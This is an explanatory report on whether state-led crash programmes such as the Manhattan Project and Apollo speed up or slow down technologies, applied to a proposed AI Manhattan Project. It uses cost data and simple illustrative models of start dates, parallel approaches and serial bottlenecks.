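# Do crash programmes speed up or slow down dangerous technologies? Start dates, durations and the case of AI

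## What is a crash programme, and what would count as speeding up or slowing down?

A crash programme is a large, state-led effort to build a particular technology as fast as possible. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The next most common example is the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Their success made the idea popular well outside weapons and space. The historian Alex Wellerstein observed in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that almost every week somebody asks for a new Manhattan Project for something like cancer or solar power.

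Artificial intelligence has since joined the list. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Crash programmes probably do often make a technology arrive sooner, as the people who propose them generally assume. But they may not if a government starts before the science is ready, or takes staff and materials away from others who were making progress. A project that starts early also tends to take longer, because it has less to build on, so one that starts late may take less time and still finish later.

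### Urgency, priority and scale

No sharp line separates a crash programme from an ordinary big project, as Levin and Maas (2020) concede in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on when a state might decide to race for AGI. They treat massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential features of the Manhattan Project, and its secluded laboratory as incidental. As a rough guide, they suggest that a crash programme has ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects and aims to do in a few years what would otherwise take a decade or more. Priority over other users of scarce goods is a third essential feature, because money alone did not secure steel in a war economy.

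Managers of a crash programme skip steps to save time, and accept waste that a slower programme would avoid. A manufacturer would normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before building a full-sized one. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's managers left out that stage, which led to intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Crash Programs and Logistic Snowball* (1961) reports that emergency programmes in general often start producing components before anyone has tested the prototypes well. The article describes this as perhaps the most expensive feature of such programmes.

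During the war the US government set priorities by rating orders for urgency, and manufacturers had to schedule them accordingly. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the bomb project, described in its official history how it used this system. Its standing rating stayed level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, but from 26 September 1942 it could give a higher rating, AAA, to orders that needed it. It also drew allotments of steel, copper and aluminium, and obtained hundreds of special directives that kept its orders in place on factory schedules or moved them up. In May 1944 the Under Secretary of War described the project's priority as "above that of any other activity". The District concluded that the project could not have succeeded without this priority. It was judging its own privileges, but a project that needed so much scarce material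 could hardly have kept its pace without them.

Giving one programme priority leaves fewer resources for others. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* repeats an estimate that the bomb was consuming more than half of all Army construction labour and steel in 1943. The Manhattan District tried to limit the shortages this caused, for instance by using silver instead of copper and buying second-hand machine tools. The U.S. Naval Institute article points out that in peacetime, established programmes have fixed budget ceilings, so an overriding priority elsewhere forces cuts in them.

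Scale is harder to define, and total cost is a poor measure of it. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, Deborah Stine compared the first two programmes with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. In 2008 dollars, the energy research cost $118 billion, Apollo $98 billion and the Manhattan Project $22 billion. But the energy spending was spread over 35 fiscal years, peaked at no more than about 0.1% of gross domestic product (GDP), and served several goals that sometimes conflicted, so it would not count as a crash programme. Large scientific instruments fall short for a similar reason. Levin and Maas estimate that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, cost about $475 million a year over ten years of construction, shared among several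 countries.

### How large were the Manhattan Project and Apollo?

Spending in the peak year as a share of GDP is the better measure, since it shows how much of its economy a country was willing to divert at one time. Published figures differ, however. Stine gives 0.4% for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and so do Levin and Maas. Berg and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, agree on the Manhattan Project but give 0.8% for Apollo's peak. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% in one place and "about a two-thousandth", or 0.05%, in another.

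Budget data settle most of this. Ord puts the cost of the whole American bomb programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, with 51% of it, or about $0.93 billion, falling in 1944. Stine reports $3.0 billion for Apollo in fiscal year 1966, out of $4.5 billion for all of NASA. The GDP figures come from *Gross Domestic Product*, a series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

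| Programme and peak year | Spending | US GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.93 billion | $224.4 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, fiscal 1966 | $3.0 billion | $813.4 billion | 0.37% |
| All of NASA, fiscal 1966 | $4.5 billion | $813.4 billion | 0.55% |

Fiscal year 1966 began in July 1965, so it is arguably fairer to divide Apollo's spending by the average of 1965 and 1966 GDP. That raises its share only to 0.39%. About 0.4% is right for both programmes.

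The 0.8% figure covers all of NASA, as Berg and Ho say, and NASA did a good deal besides Apollo. Even for the whole agency, it looks high against Stine's budget numbers. Ord's figure of one two-thousandth may come from comparing a month's spending with a year's GDP. One two-thousandth of GDP in 1944 was $112 million, and the Manhattan Project spent an average of $78 million a month that year, so the figure would fit spending in a busy month.

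A note to the table in Stine's report places the Manhattan Project's peak in 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, and Ord's breakdown implies the same year. Stine's percentages also fit 1944. She puts the project's peak share of federal spending at 1.0%, and $0.93 billion is 1.0% of the $91.3 billion in outlays that the budget table *Receipts/Outlays Deficits* lists for 1944. One per cent of the much smaller 1946 budget would have been only 0.24% of GDP.

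Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share, because the wartime government was so much larger relative to the economy. Ord calculates that the bomb cost the equivalent of nine days of American wartime military spending. But the project had a little over 125,000 people at work in June 1944, or about one in five hundred American workers. Wellerstein (2013) shows in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the money paid for plants to produce the uranium and plutonium, and 4% for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

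At the size of the American economy in 2025, 0.4% of GDP is about $123 billion a year.

### Duration, arrival date and timeline

Estimates of how long the Manhattan Project took differ mainly over when it began. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of nuclear fission to a usable bomb, but only three from when the government fully committed itself. Levin and Maas say three and a half years. Atomic Archive gives two and a half, from early 1943 to Hiroshima.

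The most useful start date is the date of full political and financial commitment, because a crash programme only really begins then. For the Manhattan Project, Ord places this in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project gained its high priority. A poorly run committee had overseen the work for about three years before that, during which the government spent about $15 million. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much. The crash programme therefore took just under three years, from September 1942 to the first test explosion in July 1945.

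Duration is the time from a project's start date to its first working result. The arrival date is the date the technology first works, and a timeline is the time from today until then. A project's duration and timeline are equal on the day it starts, which is probably why people confuse them, but they differ on any other day.

Suppose a government can launch a crash programme either now, in year 0, or in year 5. If it launches now, the researchers must first work out a lot of basic science, and the project takes ten years. If it waits, universities and industry will have done some of that work by then, and the project takes seven years. With no crash programme, the technology would arrive in year 15.

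| | Duration | Arrival date | Timeline from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 years | Year 10 | 10 years |
| Start in year 5 | 7 years | Year 12 | 12 years |
| No crash programme | – | Year 15 | 15 years |

In the example, "earlier projects take longer" and "later starts yield longer timelines" are both true. The first claim compares durations, which are ten years for the early project and seven for the late one. The second compares finish dates, which are year 10 for the early project and year 12 for the late one. Both claims hold when each year of waiting shortens the project, but by less than a year. Here, waiting five years shortened it by three. If the wait had shortened it by six years, the late project would have taken four years and finished in year 9, before the early one. Only evidence can show whether that happens with real technologies.

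### Faster than what?

A programme speeds up a technology if the technology arrives earlier than it would have without the programme. The date without the programme is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. In the example, the early project brings the technology forward by five years. The late project takes less time but brings it forward by only three, so a fast project doesn't prove that the programme made much difference.

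The comparison depends heavily on who else is working on the technology. Stine notes that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas energy technology has to sell to private buyers. No company in 1942 was going to build a uranium-separation plant for a weapon, and there was no market for lunar landers. In such cases the background progress, meaning progress that would happen without the programme, comes from university science and other governments. If both are slow, nearly everything the programme achieves counts as time gained, though the amount is hard to estimate because there is no commercial trend to extrapolate.

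Where private firms are already building the technology, a crash programme's effect is the difference between its arrival date and theirs, and the programme may be the later of the two. Suppose firms are on course to finish in year 8, but in year 2 the state takes over their staff and equipment and finishes in year 6. The project lasted four years but brought the technology forward by only two. If the merger had gone badly, with months lost to security clearances and quarrels over whose design to use, the project might have finished in year 9. It would then have delayed the technology by a year, even though it succeeded and its managers might well have got the credit.

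AI is a case of this second kind, so Berg and Ho measure their imagined project against the private trend. The government would initiate the project, pool the computing power that private firms own, and raise investment to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached. In July 2025 they estimated that this could put the size of the largest AI training run about two years ahead of schedule. Pooling with little other help would gain about a year. They assumed ample money and political support. Because computing power is only one ingredient of AI progress, the estimate is a weaker guide to when AGI would arrive.

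Their figures also show why it is hard to define a crash programme by its size. In 2020 Levin and Maas described spending on this scale as effectively beyond the means of private companies. Five years later Berg and Ho found that even $244 billion a year, their figure for spending at Apollo's share of GDP, was in line with a simple extrapolation of what American companies were paying the chip designer NVIDIA for AI hardware. If firms would have spent the money anyway, a government that spends it instead does not obviously speed anything up. But it would add direction, pooled resources and first claim on scarce goods such as chips and electricity.

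### When sooner may be worse

For a vaccine or an improved solar cell, sooner is better, so the argument over a crash programme is mostly about whether the time gained is worth the cost. If a technology could kill a great many people or escape its makers' control, the speed-up itself may be the harm, because it leaves less time to find safeguards and agree on rules. Speeding up is not always harmful in such cases, though. Ord recounts that fear of Germany getting the bomb first was a key motive for the American and British projects, and anyone who shared that fear had reason to want an Allied bomb early.

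How long a project takes matters separately from when the technology arrives. A longer project gives governments and outside scientists more time to notice what is coming and respond while the technology is still being developed. In the example, starting now means ten years of development, with the technology arriving in year 10. Waiting delays arrival by two years but shortens development to seven. Which is safer depends a good deal on whether people can prepare during the years of waiting or can learn what they need only from early versions of the technology.

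Governments may have to make this choice quickly for AI. Levin and Maas argued that states find it easy to support cooperation on AI while AGI seems out of reach at any price, but that a few theoretical breakthroughs could suddenly change this. Once officials believed that a few years of massive spending would be enough to build AGI, each government would have a reason to start before the others.

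## Does an earlier start make a project longer, and does it still finish sooner?

An earlier start usually makes a project longer, but the project still usually finishes sooner, as in the earlier example of a project that could start now or in year 5. The early project finishes first because a crash programme gets through the extra work faster than others would have. But starting early gains nothing if money can't yet speed up the work, and it can lose time if the programme disrupts existing research or commits to tools that soon go out of date.

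A simple illustrative model, original to this report, helps to separate these cases. Its numbers do not describe any real technology.

### The lower foundation

Suppose a technology needs a fixed amount of work, R, which covers everything from basic science to training engineers and building factories. Background progress completes b units of this work a year. A programme starts in year s, and from then on the total rate, including outsiders' work, is c units a year.

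By then, background progress has completed bs units, which form the foundation the programme can use. R − bs units remain, so:

- Duration = (R − bs)/c
- Arrival date = s + (R − bs)/c

Let R = 20, b = 1 and c = 4. One unit is then the work the world would do in a year without a programme, and the programme works four times as fast.

| Start | Work already done | Duration | Arrival date | Years gained |
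|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 units | 5 years | Year 5 | 15 |
| Year 8 | 8 units | 3 years | Year 11 | 9 |
| Year 16 | 16 units | 1 year | Year 17 | 3 |
| No programme | – | – | Year 20 | – |

The programme that starts in year 0 takes five times as long as the one that starts in year 16, but it delivers the technology 12 years earlier. Both work at the same rate, and the late programme is shorter because it has less to do, so its shorter duration is not evidence that it was better run.

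If a programme starts a year later, background progress does b units of work during that year, which the programme would have needed b/c years to do. The delay therefore shortens the project by b/c years and postpones the technology by 1 − b/c years. In the example, the project is three months shorter and the technology arrives nine months later. The two amounts always add up to the year of delay, so the more the delay shortens the project, the less it postpones the technology.

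The start date affects duration most when the programme is hardly faster than background progress. If c were only 1.25, a start in year 0 would take 16 years and a start in year 8 would take 9.6. Waiting eight years would shorten the project by 6.4 years and delay its arrival by only 1.6 years. With a c of 20, the project would take one year from a start in year 0 and a little over seven months from a start in year 8, so waiting would delay arrival by nearly the full eight years. If late projects turn out to be much shorter than early ones in practice, that may be a sign that starting early gained little time. The sign is weak, because real projects also differ in money and skill, and therefore in c.

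### When the early years buy little or nothing

The model favours an early start so strongly because it assumes that money speeds up the work from the first day. Suppose instead that money adds no speed before year 10, perhaps because a basic discovery has to come first. Until then, work continues at the background rate whether or not a programme exists. In year 10 there are 10 units left, which take the programme two and a half years. Programmes that start in years 0, 8 and 10 all finish in year 12.5, but they last 12.5, 4.5 and 2.5 years. Each year of waiting, up to year 10, shortens the project by a year, and a government that starts in year 0 pays for ten years of a programme that adds no speed.

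However, early money can bring the finish date forward even if it works poorly. If it only doubled the rate of progress before year 10, a programme that started in year 0 would finish in year 10, still two and a half years ahead of one that started in year 10.

A premature programme could also slow progress. It might take good scientists away from productive research before it has a use for them, stop them from publishing, or put most of the field to work on an approach that fails. Suppose that running a programme before year 10 halves the rate of progress until then. If the programme starts in year 0, only 5 units are complete by year 10. The other 15 take 3.75 years, and the technology arrives in year 13.75. If the programme starts in year 10, 10 units are already complete, and the technology arrives in year 12.5, which is 15 months earlier.

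Even then, the technology arrives sooner with the premature programme than with no programme, which would mean waiting until year 20. Showing that a government started too soon therefore does not show that it should never have started. The early programme delays the technology only if the damage lasts much longer or the government loses patience. If the government cancels the programme in year 10, just before money starts to help, 15 units are left with only background progress to complete them, and the technology arrives in year 25.

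In the last case, the programme is always slower than background progress, so c is below b. If c is 0.8, a programme started in year 0 finishes in year 25, and one started in year 8 finishes in year 23. Each year of delay brings the technology forward by three months, so the best choice is never to start. A programme that ran alongside existing research could not slow progress, since it would only add to the total. To slow progress, a programme would have to take over other people's staff and equipment and use them worse, as in the earlier example of a badly run merger of private firms.

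The table gives the arrival date in each case.

| Assumption | Start in year 0 | Start in year 8 | Start in year 10 | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money works from the start | Year 5 | Year 11 | Year 12.5 | Year 20 |
| Money has no effect before year 10 | Year 12.5 | Year 12.5 | Year 12.5 | Year 20 |
| Programme halves progress before year 10 | Year 13.75 | Year 12.75 | Year 12.5 | Year 20 |
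| Programme is always slower (c = 0.8) | Year 25 | Year 23 | Year 22.5 | Year 20 |

### When waiting wins outright

An early project can also finish after a later one even if it does no damage. This happens if each project has to keep the tools it started with and the available tools are improving quickly.

A long computation is the easiest example. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, works out when a researcher with a fixed budget should put off buying a computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the algebra is sound. It takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and assumes that the researcher buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

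Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting adds to the first term and reduces the second. For a job shorter than about 26 months (18/ln 2, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, roughly 0.69), the first effect is always larger, so the researcher should start at once. For a longer job, waiting brings the finish date forward, up to a point.

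The 26-month threshold comes from the rate at which computers get faster. Doubling every 18 months means growth of about 3.85% a month, so each month of waiting takes about 3.85% off the running time. On a 26-month job that saves one month, which is as long as the wait. On a longer job waiting saves more time than it takes, so the researcher should keep waiting until a new machine could do the job in 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on current hardware. Waiting a year, then buying a computer and running it for 26 months, finishes the job about three months sooner than starting immediately.

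The same reasoning applies to a spaceship that cannot be improved after launch. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considered a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. As the website Centauri Dreams explains, a ship launched today at 150 kilometres a second would need 12,000 years to get there. If the speed of travel doubles every century, travellers who wait 690 years can make the journey in about 100 and arrive 790 years from now, passing the first ship early in its voyage.

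Kennedy called this situation an incentive trap, in which travellers who always expect a faster ship to overtake them may never leave. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) goes further, postulating that a later probe will always arrive first, but accepts that this eventually stops being true. Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds when that happens. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey would take 145 years. A ship that leaves after that is faster, but not by enough to make up for the extra wait.

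Kennedy's numbers follow the same rule as the computer example. A doubling time of 100 years divided by ln 2 gives 144 years, almost exactly the length of the best voyage. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, derived that travellers gain nothing by waiting if they can already reach their target within the doubling time divided by ln 2. Heller reports Kennedy's total as 712 years instead of 780, and treats Kennedy's growth rate of 1.4% a year as growth in speed. But Kennedy's figures of 635 and 145 years fit growth in speed of about 0.7% a year. The 1.4% could be growth in the available energy, since a ship needs four times as much energy to go twice as fast.

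The growth rate matters far more than this discrepancy. Heller found that the top speeds of vehicles, from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 space probe, had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, the threshold falls from 144 years to about 22. A voyage that would take 100 years today should then leave 33 years from now and arrive 55 years from now. Kennedy's 12,000-year voyage should leave after about 137 years and arrive after about 158, some six centuries sooner than in Kennedy's answer. Heller did not claim that the trend would continue, and speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light.

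Waiting therefore helps only if other people keep making progress. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same advice about computers, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail. If computers stopped improving today, the researcher with the 41-month job who waited a year would finish in month 53. Kennedy also argued that a change in growth rates could make it better to leave earlier, and thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough.

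### Projects that can change their tools

Both examples depend on the project being stuck with its original technology. Kennedy (2013) states that the spaceship travellers' technology stays at the same level once they have left. The researcher is stuck with the computer because it took the whole budget.

The result changes completely if the researcher can replace the computer. The table compares starting now with waiting 40 months, which is close to the best wait under the original rules, for a job that would take 120 months on a machine bought today. In the second row, the researcher always has the newest machine at no extra cost, for instance by renting.

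| | Start now | Wait 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, bought at the start | Month 120 | Month 66 |
| Always the newest computer | Month 45 | Month 58 |

Waiting saves four and a half years if the researcher uses a single computer throughout, but loses 13 months if the researcher can upgrade along the way. With upgrades, a researcher who starts now gets the same improvements as one who waits, and has also done 40 months of work.

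This applies well beyond computers. An early project that can do everything a late one would do, on the same dates, cannot finish after it. The late project can finish first only if something stops the early one from copying it. The early project may be unable to change its tools, or it may have spent the money it needs for new ones. It may also have damaged the research that both projects depend on, as in the case where a premature programme halves progress.

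In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same calculation to AI training runs, the periods of computation in which a model learns from data. In their basic version, a developer has a deadline and a fixed budget, and wants as much computation as possible. Chip performance per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, so the longest worthwhile run was 3.6 years, because a later run on better chips would overtake anything longer. Budgets were also rising fast. If a developer could not add chips during a run, it had reason to wait for more money as well as better chips, and the limit fell to about nine months. If it could spend new money on new chips during the run, it no longer had a reason to wait for a larger budget, and the limit went back up to 3.6 years.

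A developer commits to a training method as well as to chips. Methods were also improving, and a developer may find it hard to change the method once a run has begun. In an analysis added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues found that a developer who can add chips but cannot change the method should keep runs to about ten months.

Developers probably don't make this calculation in practice. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the theory with data on 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which was within most of the theory's limits. But the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, and there was no sign that developers were giving up running time to get better ones. Researchers who replied to questions said that hardware and software progress was too hard to predict, and that OpenAI had changed its hardware partway through training GPT-4.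 So the theory may be right about which runs are too long but poorly describe how developers choose when to start.

Most crash programmes can use some, but not all, of the improvements that appear after they start. Scientists can read new results and buy new instruments at any time, but a factory built around one process is expensive to convert. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, represents this in a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI. An early system captures a fraction ρ (rho) of later improvements without a second large investment. If the best available tools go from a value of 100 to 200, a system with a ρ of 0.25 reaches only 125. Faster outside progress makes waiting more attractive when ρ is low, but a company with a high ρ can commit early and lose little. Tewari is an investor and the model leaves out competitors, so its conclusions do not apply directly to states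 in a race, but it is still useful to ask how high ρ is for a given programme. A programme can keep ρ high by delaying its choice of design or by developing several designs at once, though this duplicates some work.

An early programme can also be overtaken without delaying the technology. Kennedy pointed out that a civilisation could launch several ships. If it sends a slow one now and a fast one in six centuries, the slow one may be a waste, but it does not delay the fast one. A failed early programme delays the technology only if it uses up something a later one would have needed, such as skilled people, scarce materials or politicians' willingness to pay.

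### Uncertainty, acceleration and learning by doing

The model assumes that everyone knows how much work remains, but in reality this may be the hardest thing to judge. Suppose the remaining work, R, is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units. A programme that starts in year 0 will take either two and a half years or seven and a half, and the government cannot tell which when it commits the money. If it waits until year 16, it may find that the technology arrived in year 10 without any programme, or that 14 units remain, which would take a programme three and a half years. Waiting delays the technology in both cases, but it can spare the government from paying for something that was going to happen anyway.

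A government has options between full commitment and doing nothing. In Tewari's model, a company can also run a pilot, which costs less than full adoption and lets the company learn about its own needs. Greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and of the pilot, but not of committing at once, because a company that waits or runs a pilot can still decline to go ahead. The pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The committee work before the Manhattan Project was roughly this kind of pilot. A state that is unsure how hard a technology is can gain a good deal from inexpensive research before it starts a crash programme.

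Assuming a constant rate of background progress is another simplification. Suppose instead that both b and c grow by about 10% a year, as they might if better tools kept speeding up research. With no programme, the technology would then arrive in year 11 instead of year 20. A programme that starts in year 0 would finish just after year 4, bringing arrival forward by about seven years instead of 15. At the outset, each year of delay would postpone arrival by about six months instead of nine. Acceleration therefore reduces the effect of waiting, but it cannot by itself make a later start finish sooner as long as the early programme benefits from it too.

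Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect in a model of AI development. In the model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research takes 22.1 months to reach a milestone instead of 18. The delay is this small partly because computing power has diminishing returns, so the lab would take only about 25.5 months even if its total computing power stayed the same. Growth in that total shortens the time by more than three months.

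Perhaps the model's most serious omission is that some knowledge may come only from running the programme, which favours an early start. The model assumes that background progress will eventually do any part of the work, so a government that waits has less left to do. Suppose instead that background progress completes the first 12 units and then stops, because the last 8 require large plants that nobody else has a reason to build. Projects started in years 0 and 8 still finish in years 5 and 11. A project started in year 16 now has 8 units left instead of 4, so it takes two years and finishes in year 18. After year 12, each further year of delay postpones the technology by a full year, and without a programme it never arrives.

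A related idea in economics is the experience curve, in which a technology gets cheaper as people produce more of it. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses a model in which costs fall only through production, so waiting cannot make a technology cheaper unless somebody else is producing it. According to the paper, waiting can be a reasonable strategy for a technology that starts out very expensive if costs also fall over time regardless of production.

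A reader's comment on Centauri Dreams illustrates the value of learning by doing and the need for others to keep producing while one person waits. In 1982 the reader ran a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine. By the time of the comment, a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. The early run was still useful because the reader learned from writing and testing the code. The reader also argued that if everyone had waited for a better computer, sales would have collapsed and the better computer would never have appeared.

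## When can extra money and people buy time?

In the illustrative model, the crash programme ran at a fixed speed, four times that of background progress. A real programme's speed depends largely on how much of the remaining work people can do at the same time. A government can pay for more teams and finish sooner if the work splits into many separate tasks, but most of the extra staff will have little to do if each step depends on the result of the one before.

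### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas call this property of a problem its surface area. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs from the best few people in a field, and a government cannot speed these up much by hiring thousands of others. A problem with a large surface area has well-defined parts that many teams can work on in parallel. Basic research enlarges the surface area by identifying these parts.

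Their example is an imaginary bomb programme that starts in 1932. Even if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on it, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share, they think it would probably not have had a working bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem down into tasks such as separating isotopes or designing explosive lenses, so officials would not have known what to spend the money on. The claim is hard to dispute, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. But the money would also have paid for many more laboratories, one of which might well have found fission earlier, and the bomb could then have arrived before 1945.

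Levin and Maas describe a technology as being on a runway once scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions clearly. From there, a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish within a few years. They saw three possibilities for AGI. The field might still be approaching the runway. It might already be there, so that larger models, more data and more computing power would be enough. Or there might never be a runway, because one late discovery would suddenly make existing computers and software sufficient, releasing an overhang of unused capacity. In that case, a massive programme would have had little to contribute.

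In 2020 they thought AI was most likely still approaching the runway, mainly because of how companies and governments were behaving. Almost no leading lab said it had a full plan for AGI, none had annual funding of several billion dollars, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state project. Five technology companies each had annual research budgets above $10 billion, so a lab with a convincing plan could probably have found a backer.

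The evidence on funding has since reversed, as Berg and Ho's figures for American firms' spending on AI hardware show. By Levin and Maas's test, this suggests that the surface area has grown, at least for work that depends on computing power. It does not prove that money can complete the work, because investors can also misjudge a problem.

### The price of speed

Even where money can buy time, each further year saved usually costs more than the last. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) restates three reasons for this from a 1962 book on weapons development by the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer. Adding staff brings diminishing returns. Managers in a hurry start one step before they have all the useful results from the previous one. They also pay for several approaches at once, in case some fail.

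As a made-up example, suppose a project has overheads of $1 billion a year, and the work itself costs $36 billion divided by the number of years the project lasts.

| Duration | Overheads | Cost of the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | $9 billion | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| 6 years | $6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 years | $4 billion | $9 billion | $13 billion |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion |
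| 2 years | $2 billion | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 year | $1 billion | $36 billion | $37 billion |

Shortening the project from three years to two adds $5 billion to the cost, and shortening it from two years to one adds another $17 billion. Economists call a cost curve of this shape convex.

Above six years, however, shortening a project also saves money, because overheads run for less time. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was always the least expensive. He could have been right about slow projects, but crash programmes are usually well past the point where going faster saves money.

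Scherer's rule is to keep shortening a project until saving another year would cost more than having the result a year earlier is worth. In the example, a result worth $4 billion a year justifies a three-year project, and one worth $20 billion a year justifies finishing in one. Governments at war accept so much waste because early results are worth so much to them. If early arrival would do harm, the rule favours a slower project even when speeding it up would cost little.

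Evidence from real projects is harder to get, because researchers can rarely run the same project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on the shape of the curve for 29 product innovations and analysed what determines its elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project becomes 1% shorter. But developing a commercial product is very different from building a bomb, so these data are a weak guide to the cost of speed in a crash programme.

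### Trying several approaches at once

If nobody knows which design will work, a programme can save time by testing several at once. The economist Richard Nelson made this case in 1961 with the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer retells. The Air Force starts by building one or more prototypes, each of which costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of showing that its design is good. If at least one design is good, finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. If none is, it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

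With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chance of at least one good design is 64%. The expected cost is $20 million for the prototypes, plus 0.64 × $50 million and 0.36 × $100 million, for a total of $88 million. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
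| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

The second prototype saves both time and money, because it often spares the Air Force from finishing a poor design. After that, saving more time costs more money. Nelson assumed that avoiding a month's delay was worth $1 million to the Air Force, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

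Scherer objected that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force drops a poor design and tries again, up to three times, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than with any number of parallel prototypes. But the aircraft then takes 65.7 months. Testing in parallel is therefore mainly a way to buy time, even though the second prototype appears to add no cost in Nelson's table.

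Scherer had already worked out a more general version in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966). If N independent approaches each have a probability q of failing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − q^N. For ten approaches with a 20% chance of success each, that is 89%. If each approach takes a year, a programme can run all ten at once, or run a few at a time and stop when one works. The averages below follow from Scherer's formulas.

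| Approaches at a time | Longest possible time | Average time | Average number paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 years | 1.3 years | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

Running two approaches at a time instead of one saves two years on average and adds about half the cost of one approach. Going from five at a time to ten saves only four months and adds more than the cost of three approaches. Speed also adds more to the cost when a government wants a higher chance of success. In Scherer's comparison, running every approach at once instead of spreading them over 25 periods multiplied expected cost by about 1.4 when the target was a 50% chance of success, and by about 4.3 when it was 99%.

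The calculation depends heavily on the approaches being independent. Suppose all ten rely on the same physical principle, which has a 50% chance of being right, and each has a 40% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 89% to about 50%. Scherer warned that approaches become linked like this when one organisation runs them all, because its teams tend to follow the ideas its scientific leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, which protect a missile's warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry.

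In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought parallel efforts were most suitable when the technical advance is large, the best route is uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions but not the third, because it had to build several enormous plants to keep more than one route available.

### Serial bottlenecks and Brooks's law

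A serial bottleneck is a step that must wait for an earlier one and that extra money cannot shorten much. The computer architect Gene Amdahl's formula of 1967 shows how strongly such steps limit a programme. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), applies it to organisations. If n teams can share out a fraction p of the work evenly, the project takes at best

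(1 − p) + p/n

of the time that one team would need. The table applies the formula to a project that would take one team 20 years.

| Share of work that teams can divide | 10 teams | 100 teams | Unlimited teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

When teams can divide only half the work, going from ten teams to a hundred saves less than a year. Research that raises the divisible share to 90% cuts a ten-team programme from 11 years to under four. Such research is the main reason a late programme can be so much shorter than an early one with the same budget.

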